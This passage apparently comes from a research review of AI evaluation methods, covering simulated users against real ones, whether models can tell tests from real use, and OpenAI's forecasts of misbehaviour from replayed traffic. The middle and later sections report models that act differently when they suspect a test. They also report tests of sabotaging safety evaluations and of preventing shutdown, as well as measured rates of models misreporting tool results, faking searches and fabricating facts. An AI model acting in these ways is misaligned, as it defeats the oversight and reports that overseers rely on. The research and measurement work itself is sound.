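In the running example, the limit is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, and the actual difference was 16. If the model had passed 80% of every category, the difference would have been zero, even with a distance of 0.6.

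A small distance can matter a great deal if the two sets differ in their share of prompts on which a model fails. In the earlier example with two models and users in distress, raising those users' share of traffic from 1% to 5% changed which model had fewer failures, even though the total variation distance between the two mixes is only 0.04.

*MixEval* shows that a benchmark needs more than typical topics to rank models well. BoolQ covers topics much closer to what people ask than GSM8K, which contains only primary-school sums. But BoolQ's ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.37 with Arena's, compared with 0.78 for GSM8K. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty is one of the other factors. A test can separate strong models from weak ones even if its topics are unusual, and one on familiar topics may be too easy or may measure a skill that Arena's voters don't notice.

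The LENS results suggest the same, though less clearly. The user groups were slightly closer in text than the time periods (0.61 against 0.54), but models lost twice as often in the user-group comparisons. This is partly because the matching model's training data in the time comparisons could also include prompts from the earlier periods, so the two models had more in common. Within the time comparisons, losses tended to rise as the prompts grew further apart. California and Tokyo, which were unusually similar for two places (0.54), also had a lower loss rate than average, at 77%.

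Embeddings can also miss details that change a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues removed nearly all of Gemma's errors by renaming two inputs in the script, but an embedding model would probably give both versions almost the same vector.

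## Can a model playing the user replace real users in tests?

A model playing the user can help a tester find faults or compare systems that clearly differ in quality. It is a poor substitute for real users when the tester wants to know how often they will succeed or how satisfied they will be.

A user simulator needs a goal, such as returning an air purifier to an online shop, and a rule for ending the conversation. It often has a persona too, such as an impatient customer who writes short answers.

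A simulator can respond to whatever a new assistant writes, unlike a script or a logged conversation. People can too, but comparing ten agents on 165 tasks with three people per task would take 4,950 conversations.

### The same errands with people and with models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Three groups of people went through all the tasks. They played the customer from written instructions and then rated the agent, which was always GPT-5.2.

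The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, probably because they were easier to serve. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In the air purifier task, one person answered a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", couldn't say which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote polite full sentences and finished in three turns.

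Zhou and colleagues combine six scores, each from 0 to 100, into an average they call the User-Sim Index. Four of the scores compare behaviour. For a trait such as politeness, which appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, the score is

100 × 2 × smaller share / (sum of the shares) = 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 ≈ 48

The other two compare ratings of the agent and success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators:

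| Similarity to people | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

Simulated users match real users much more closely on success rates than on style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human score of 91.9 on success rates, although its overall index was only 60.3. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate, and the overall index poorly predicts which simulators will do so.

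Ratings were a bigger problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall score was 18% of the scale too high. People also thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures. Some may have missed a wrong change to the database, but the check clearly doesn't measure how satisfied they were.

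The human baseline has weaknesses too. Participants were acting out assigned tasks, so they could misread instructions in ways a real customer wouldn't. GPT-5 also screened out conversations it classified as careless. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the screening may have removed some messy but genuine behaviour.

### Errors that cancel out in the average

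Changing the model playing the user can affect the result as much as changing the agent might. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of these tasks. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The average with US participants was close to that, at 45.2%, but the results differed more at particular levels. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulator never had, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of runs.

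Part of the first gap is probably a selection effect. The simulator had five attempts at each task, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Selection is less likely to explain the second gap, because those tasks weren't at the extreme.

The average also doesn't show the differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by 11.7 points on average for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

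Conversations with real and simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone in 62.2% of those with real users, but only 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it recover from customers' mistakes.

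### Medical advice with and without people

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested models on ten medical cases, both on their own and with users. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through cases with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with whatever source they would normally use. Participants had to name a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek.

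| Who worked on the case | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% |

The gap of at least 60 points between the top and bottom rows shows that people often didn't benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Simulated patients reproduced only 34 points of that gap, so a developer who tested with them would have expected far better results than real users got.

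Separately, the comparison with the control group shows whether the chatbots helped at all. People who used them did no better at naming conditions or choosing care than people who used their normal sources. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting people to mention symptoms they left out, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that.

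### Traits that prompting can imitate

A user's tone is fairly easy for a model to imitate, at least well enough to pass when another model is the judge. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), six models rewrote the user's side of 795 real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the users played by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by Claude itself as the most human. On two datasets built around clarifying questions, it preferred them to the real users.

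The simulated users' vocabulary didn't match real users' as well. On one of the two datasets, Claude's simulated users had a more varied vocabulary than people, while on the other, every simulator's vocabulary was less varied. GPT-4o's simulated users scored between about 0.45 and 0.81 for similarity to real ones, depending on which model judged them, and the highest score came from GPT-4o itself.

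A model playing the user can become better at convincing a judge that it's human without becoming more like the real user. When Hathidara and colleagues replaced the full description of a user's goal with a short topic, Claude's score for passing as human rose from 0.62 to 0.84 on one dataset, while its similarity to the real user fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. With no goal, both scores fell sharply.

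Prompted simulators also write too much. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with a thousand real conversations about tasks such as job applications and travel. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user. With a persona tailored to the task, it wrote 2,102, partly because it included more invented personal details. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback, so a test that relies on them exposes an assistant to little dissatisfaction.

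Instructing a model to show human flaws doesn't reliably fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why two simulators can be better than one

An individual transcript can look realistic even if the simulator produces the same kind of user every time. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* therefore compares whole populations of real and simulated users. It takes 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and has 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a new assistant.

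A language model then describes how each user makes requests, reacts to answers, supplies background and so on. The method turns these descriptions into vectors and groups them into 500 clusters, each representing a type of behaviour. To check the clusters, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the real and simulated shares from a half-and-half mixture of the two, so lower is better and 0 means a perfect match:

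| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 mixed | 0.346 | 0.572 |

Mixing the two simulators means choosing one at random for each conversation. This helps when they err in opposite directions. Suppose half of real users are curt and half are chatty. If one simulator is curt 80% of the time and the other is chatty 80% of the time, an equal mixture matches the real split. If both are chatty 80% of the time, the mixture is too. Gemma and Haiku behave alike, which is why adding Haiku only made Gemma's results worse.

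Even the better mixture remains far from real users, and mixing cannot add a kind of user that neither simulator produces. On coding, Gemini reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for another, but it seldom produced terse, commanding ones. It also added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely wrote.

### Training on what users wrote

Models trained as assistants may be a bad starting point for simulating users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations. It learned to write the person's next message from the conversation so far and a summary of the person's goal, and to output a marker where the person had ended the conversation.

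In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's multiple-choice question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o kept playing a user who didn't know the answer in only 39% of cases, compared with 80% for the weaker GPT-4o mini and 94% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real person had. UserLM-8b was much better at this but still often wrong.

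GPT-4o's score as an assistant on maths and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but this can't be confirmed from the experiment because no people did these tasks. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the required information than the other simulators did, and sometimes invented demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Either problem could lower the score without making the test more realistic.

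Later comparisons had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that UserLM-8b's feedback to the assistant was much closer to real users' feedback than any prompted model's was, although some of the real conversations they used came from the same source as UserLM-8b's training data. On τ-bench, however, UserLM-8b's index was only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. All four specially trained simulators tested on τ-bench produced lower success rates than human users did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complex instructions.

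Training on the right kind of conversation may matter more than prompting. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search engine. The default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Adjusting the prompt cut this to 11.0, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated messages, with an AUC of about 0.85. Showing the model real examples didn't help. Further training on real messages lowered the AUC to 0.45, around the level of guessing.

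The trained simulator also fooled people. Three annotators each compared 30 pairs of dialogues per simulator. They identified the real user in 28 to 30 pairs with the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 with the trained one. Guessing would give about 15, so they usually mistook the trained simulator for the real user.

The training also corrected a bias in the results. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran the real and simulated users' queries through a search system and scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top. On 116 turns where real users mostly found little, the default simulator's queries scored 0.136 higher than the real users' queries. Prompting the simulator to write short messages reduced the gap to 0.087, and the trained simulator's error of 0.014 was too small to distinguish from zero. On turns where real users found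 nothing relevant, the default simulator found something relevant 57% of the time, and the trained one 14%.

The "real users" in this study were the organisers of a search competition, who wrote the messages for its test conversations. Their style is easier to match than the public's, and the result may not hold for people searching for their own purposes.

### What to do with simulated results

Simulators are most useful for finding failures. If an agent cancels the wrong flight after a message a customer could plausibly send, the fault is real even if a simulator wrote the message. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the agent works with real users, because the simulator may never have produced the kinds of curt, confused or mistaken messages that cause trouble.

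Using simulators to rank systems is also reasonable when the systems differ clearly, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite *SimulatorArena* (2025), in which simulators given user profiles ranked assistants much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.70. Their own simulator ranked search systems similarly to human assessors, but that agreement came from its judgments of search results, not from how it wrote as a user. In the first year's data, the agreement largely disappeared among the six systems closest in quality. Both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so they can't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly.

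Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The human results can also be used to correct the success rate measured with the simulator. Suppose an agent passes 75% of 1,000 simulated tasks. People repeat 100 of those tasks, on which the agent passes 78% with the simulator and 60% with people. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 75% gives an estimated success rate of 57% with people.

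The size of the human sample limits the precision of that estimate. If the simulated and human results disagree on 30 of the 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten points, roughly the same as with the 100 human results alone. The other 900 simulated tasks improve the estimate only if the simulator is good at predicting which tasks people will fail. To measure satisfaction, the tester should ask the people who used the system.

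## Can models tell a test from real use?

Models can usually tell a test from real use when asked. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test, mostly because tests have a recognisable look. Models mention such suspicions far less often without being asked, and the evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes their behaviour.

Recognising a test can change a model's failure rate on each kind of prompt, and reweighting can't correct for that. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, it will fail about 0.5% of the time in the test and 1.9% in deployment. If recognition instead made the model fail more often, the test would overstate the risk.

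A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. It may also mention a suspicion without behaving any differently. In a well-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, unprompted, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). The remark alone doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed.

### GPT-5.2 on tests and real conversations

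Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognize tests. They used transcripts from real ChatGPT traffic, six kinds of test, and replayed traffic, where the model writes new replies to prefixes of real conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test.

Other monitors searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer.

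| Input | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
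| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Replayed traffic was close to real traffic on all three measures, which supports using it to predict how a model will behave after release. The monitor that gave zeros for the last four tests checked only for mentions of alignment tests, so GPT-5.2 may still have recognized that it was being tested.

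The 26.80% for scheming comes mostly from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.68% of them. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

The model relied heavily on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it labelled as tests often came from people testing what the model could do or asking for help with homework. Some of these labels are arguably correct, because the user really was testing the model or had pasted in a real exam question.

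If tests were rare, most of these labels would be wrong, as with alarms for suicidal messages. If one in 1,000 inputs came from a test, about 54 of every 55 inputs labelled as tests would be real. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it labelled an input as a test would therefore mostly be changing it for real users.

Models do less well on a more varied set of transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, whereas GPT-5.2's results correspond to about 0.97. One likely reason for the lower scores is that 145 of the 333 real transcripts were agent sessions, mostly coding, which may resemble tests more than ordinary chats do. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

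A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but it usually did when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a useful task.

Li and colleagues also found that models generally judged conversations with Claude to be more realistic than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. A study that compares test conversations with one model to real conversations with another may therefore partly measure differences in the models' writing styles. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 in every condition.

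### How much of the signal is format

Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognizes a test by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B. But most tests have a different layout from most real messages, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout alone.

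Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing purpose with format. In this design, the earlier message about a father's tablets would keep its real purpose if someone rewrote it as a question with four options, but it would now have the format of a test. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on exam questions and casual ShareGPT messages, and another on all four combinations:

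| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual probe: "test" | Probe trained on all four: "test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Real | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as exam questions | Real | Exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently detected exam format and little else. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without the exam layout had almost no effect on the probe, so it was not responding to formality.

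The second probe shows that some signal remains when format no longer reveals the answer, but that signal may not represent the prompt's purpose. The training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise lines from that dialogue benchmark, or the style of the model that rewrote the ShareGPT messages. An opening line of dialogue is also a weak example of a casual test. The study probed only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

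Asking models directly gives a similar result. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on Devbunova's prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, no better than guessing. These models are much weaker than GPT-5.2, so a frontier model might do better.

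The format results are compatible with OpenAI's. A model that reacts to exam format will react to most tests, whether or not it has any concept of being tested. But it may also react to homework that a student pastes in, and fail to react to a test written like an ordinary message.

### Making tests look real

Changing the format may be enough to disguise a single test question, but a test of an agent also needs a believable working environment. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the user and invents the system prompt, the tools and their results for the model being tested.

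*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) built a more careful imitation of the coding agent Claude Code on top of Petri and ran ordinary tasks through it. Models were then shown a transcript from these runs beside a real one and asked to pick out the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the task gave an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell the test from real use.

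Souly and colleagues distinguish between a model suspecting a test because of its environment and suspecting one because of the task. Better simulation can reduce suspicion caused by the environment. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do in deployment, but it biases the result less if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the Petri auditor three kinds of real material:

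- System prompts from deployed products, which the auditor could copy or adapt instead of inventing its own.
- Tool definitions, which keep the auditor from making up tools that suit the scenario suspiciously well.
- Codebases, including one with a real bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which provide files that nobody wrote for the test.

In each of 50 audits, the simulated user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the code's tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The real material raised the audits' average win rate against real Claude Code sessions from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge less often flagged transcripts as "too clean" or flagged artificial pressure from the user, but it flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor struggled to track a more complicated environment.

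Adding real material did little to raise the win rate of a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. The rate stayed near zero until Kissane and colleagues rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Even when the judge compared only real transcripts, it tended to pick harmful WildChat requests as the artificial ones. A test of a rare or dangerous situation can therefore look fake however well it is written.

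The auditor also did poorly at writing like a user, which is apparently harder than supplying realistic tools and code. Kissane and colleagues gave it many real WildChat messages to imitate in single-message tests of sycophancy, but this didn't substantially improve the win rate.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

Replaying a coding session raises a different problem, because the new model may call a tool that the old one never used. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, and gave it four sources of information:

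- The original session shows what each tool returned at the time, including errors and failed connections. An identical call can get an identical answer.
- A copy of the codebase from the same moment lets the simulator run a command and return the actual result, as long as the command needs nothing outside the copy.
- A database of calls and responses from other sessions shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
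- Read-only access to network services lets the simulator look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

The researchers tested this on a sample from roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources and 49.5% when it had all four. Each source they tested separately seemed to help.

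The higher figure is about what guessing would produce, although a stronger judge might do better. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 32.8%, because OpenAI started with a real task and a real user, while Petri's auditor had to invent most of the conversation.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

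Several studies found that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that in tests for scheming, explicit reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

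But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if the consequences seem unreal. Whether a model complies more or less may depend on the purpose it infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities rather than of its limits.

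Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with fewer harmful requests both when told they were being tested and when told the situation was real. Across 35 open models, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it instead stressed that the situation was real. If the models were more careful only when they thought they were being tested, the second message should have made them less careful. They may become more cautious when a prompt raises the stakes, or they may not believe that the situation is real.

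Other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. In Anthropic's coding audits, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic versions as in the originals. However, the judge mistook those versions for real use only a third of the time, so Sonnet may still have been able to recognise most of them as tests.

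Reasoning about oversight doesn't reliably make a model behave better. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a stage of o3's training that included no alignment tests. During this stage, the share of separate alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, but its rate of misbehaviour on many of these tests stayed high or increased.

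A model's written output is also a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a probe's scores with explicit mentions of testing in six open models, and the correlation was always below 0.19. The format problem makes the probe's scores uncertain too, so neither measure can be treated as ground truth for judging the other.

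Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training models to behave differently during tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often during tests than in deployment. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints more often during tests, by 7.0 points. The gap was 65.3 points in a smaller model. Because these models were trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models behave differently during tests.

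Outsiders may see even fewer mentions, because companies often publish only summaries of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces on one task, but in only 2.6% of the summaries.

Frequent mentions of testing are still a useful warning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model's output mentions testing in safety tests and in deployment traffic, and finds similar rates except in a jailbreak test. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

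## Which laboratory results hold on real traffic?

Laboratory tests are fairly good at showing that a behaviour exists, less good at showing which model is worse, and poor at showing how often the behaviour will happen. Forecasts based on real conversations predict rates better, but one was still wrong by a factor of 21.

A result can carry over to real traffic in four ways. Suppose that researchers test how often three models cite a source that doesn't exist, and later measure the same thing in real use (the figures are invented):

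| Model | Test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A company's old version | 12% | 0.30% |
| The same company's new version | 8% | 0.20% |
| A rival's model | 5% | 0.25% |

All three models invent sources in real use, as they did in the test, and the new version does better than the old one in both settings. The ranking did not hold, because the rival did best in the test but second best in real use. The rates in the test were also 20 to 40 times as high as in real use.

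A test that measures rates correctly will also get the ranking of models and the direction of an effect right, but it can get both right even when its rates are far off. How a test runs the models can also change their ranking. When Wang and colleagues asked models the same questions through the API and through the chat products, the two rankings agreed only loosely.

### How deployment simulation works

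Deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with an unreleased model, produces forecasts that the company can check after release. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment that copies the real product as closely as possible.
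3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the instructions for grading each one, then count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, from hateful content to false claims of having finished work. They registered their forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then revised them in April after improving the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. For earlier models, they made the forecasts in retrospect.

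GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones, so evaluation awareness probably doesn't distort the forecasts much. The forecasts do depend on the graders, however. A grader that misses half of a model's lies will do so both before and after release, so a forecast can match the later measurement even if both are too low.

### New behaviours

The best evidence that the simulation can show whether a behaviour exists comes from "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do a sum and then behaved as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated traffic would have caught this before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

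A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, which they didn't test.

### Better or worse than the last version

To judge the forecasts of direction, Williams and colleagues compared them with Challenging Prompts, the set of real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 changes in all:

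| Changes compared | Simulation had the right direction | Challenging Prompts had the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The first row is more impressive, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. A developer could instead look at the cases where the simulated rate changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The published figures include 12 such cases, and the simulated direction was correct in ten.

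Extremism accounts for half of the selected prompts' misses in the first row. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the prompts about extremism, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the other ten cases and the selected prompts in seven. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

The real rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 89 with GPT-5.2, though both methods had predicted a fall.

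### How close the rates came

Williams and colleagues measure the error in a rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts for several releases. Results for GPT-5.4 varied widely:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error |
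|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method's best forecast was for misreporting of tools (first row), which roughly tripled, almost exactly as predicted. Its worst was for calculator hacking (last row), which also roughly tripled, although the method had predicted a steep fall. A developer who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

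Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones mostly stay common from one release to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, but using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

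Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the old rates would stay the same, but the data did not support this either (p = 0.66). The forecasts were closer than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse.

Part of the reason is that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so predicting no change was often nearly right. The simulation's forecast was closer than that prediction for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

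The forecasts were more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content. The comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results. They also found they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and both errors had favoured their own method.

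### Changed prompts or an imperfect copy

A forecast can go wrong because people's prompts change after the release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product well. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. The model and the prompts then matched real use, so apart from chance, any difference from GPT-5.4's real rates came from the simulated environment. The effect of changed prompts is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on the old and new prefixes.

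Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 20 and the real rate is 60. Changed prompts then account for a factor of two and the imperfect copy for a factor of three, so the forecast is too low by a factor of six. If the real rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have looked perfect.

The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this.

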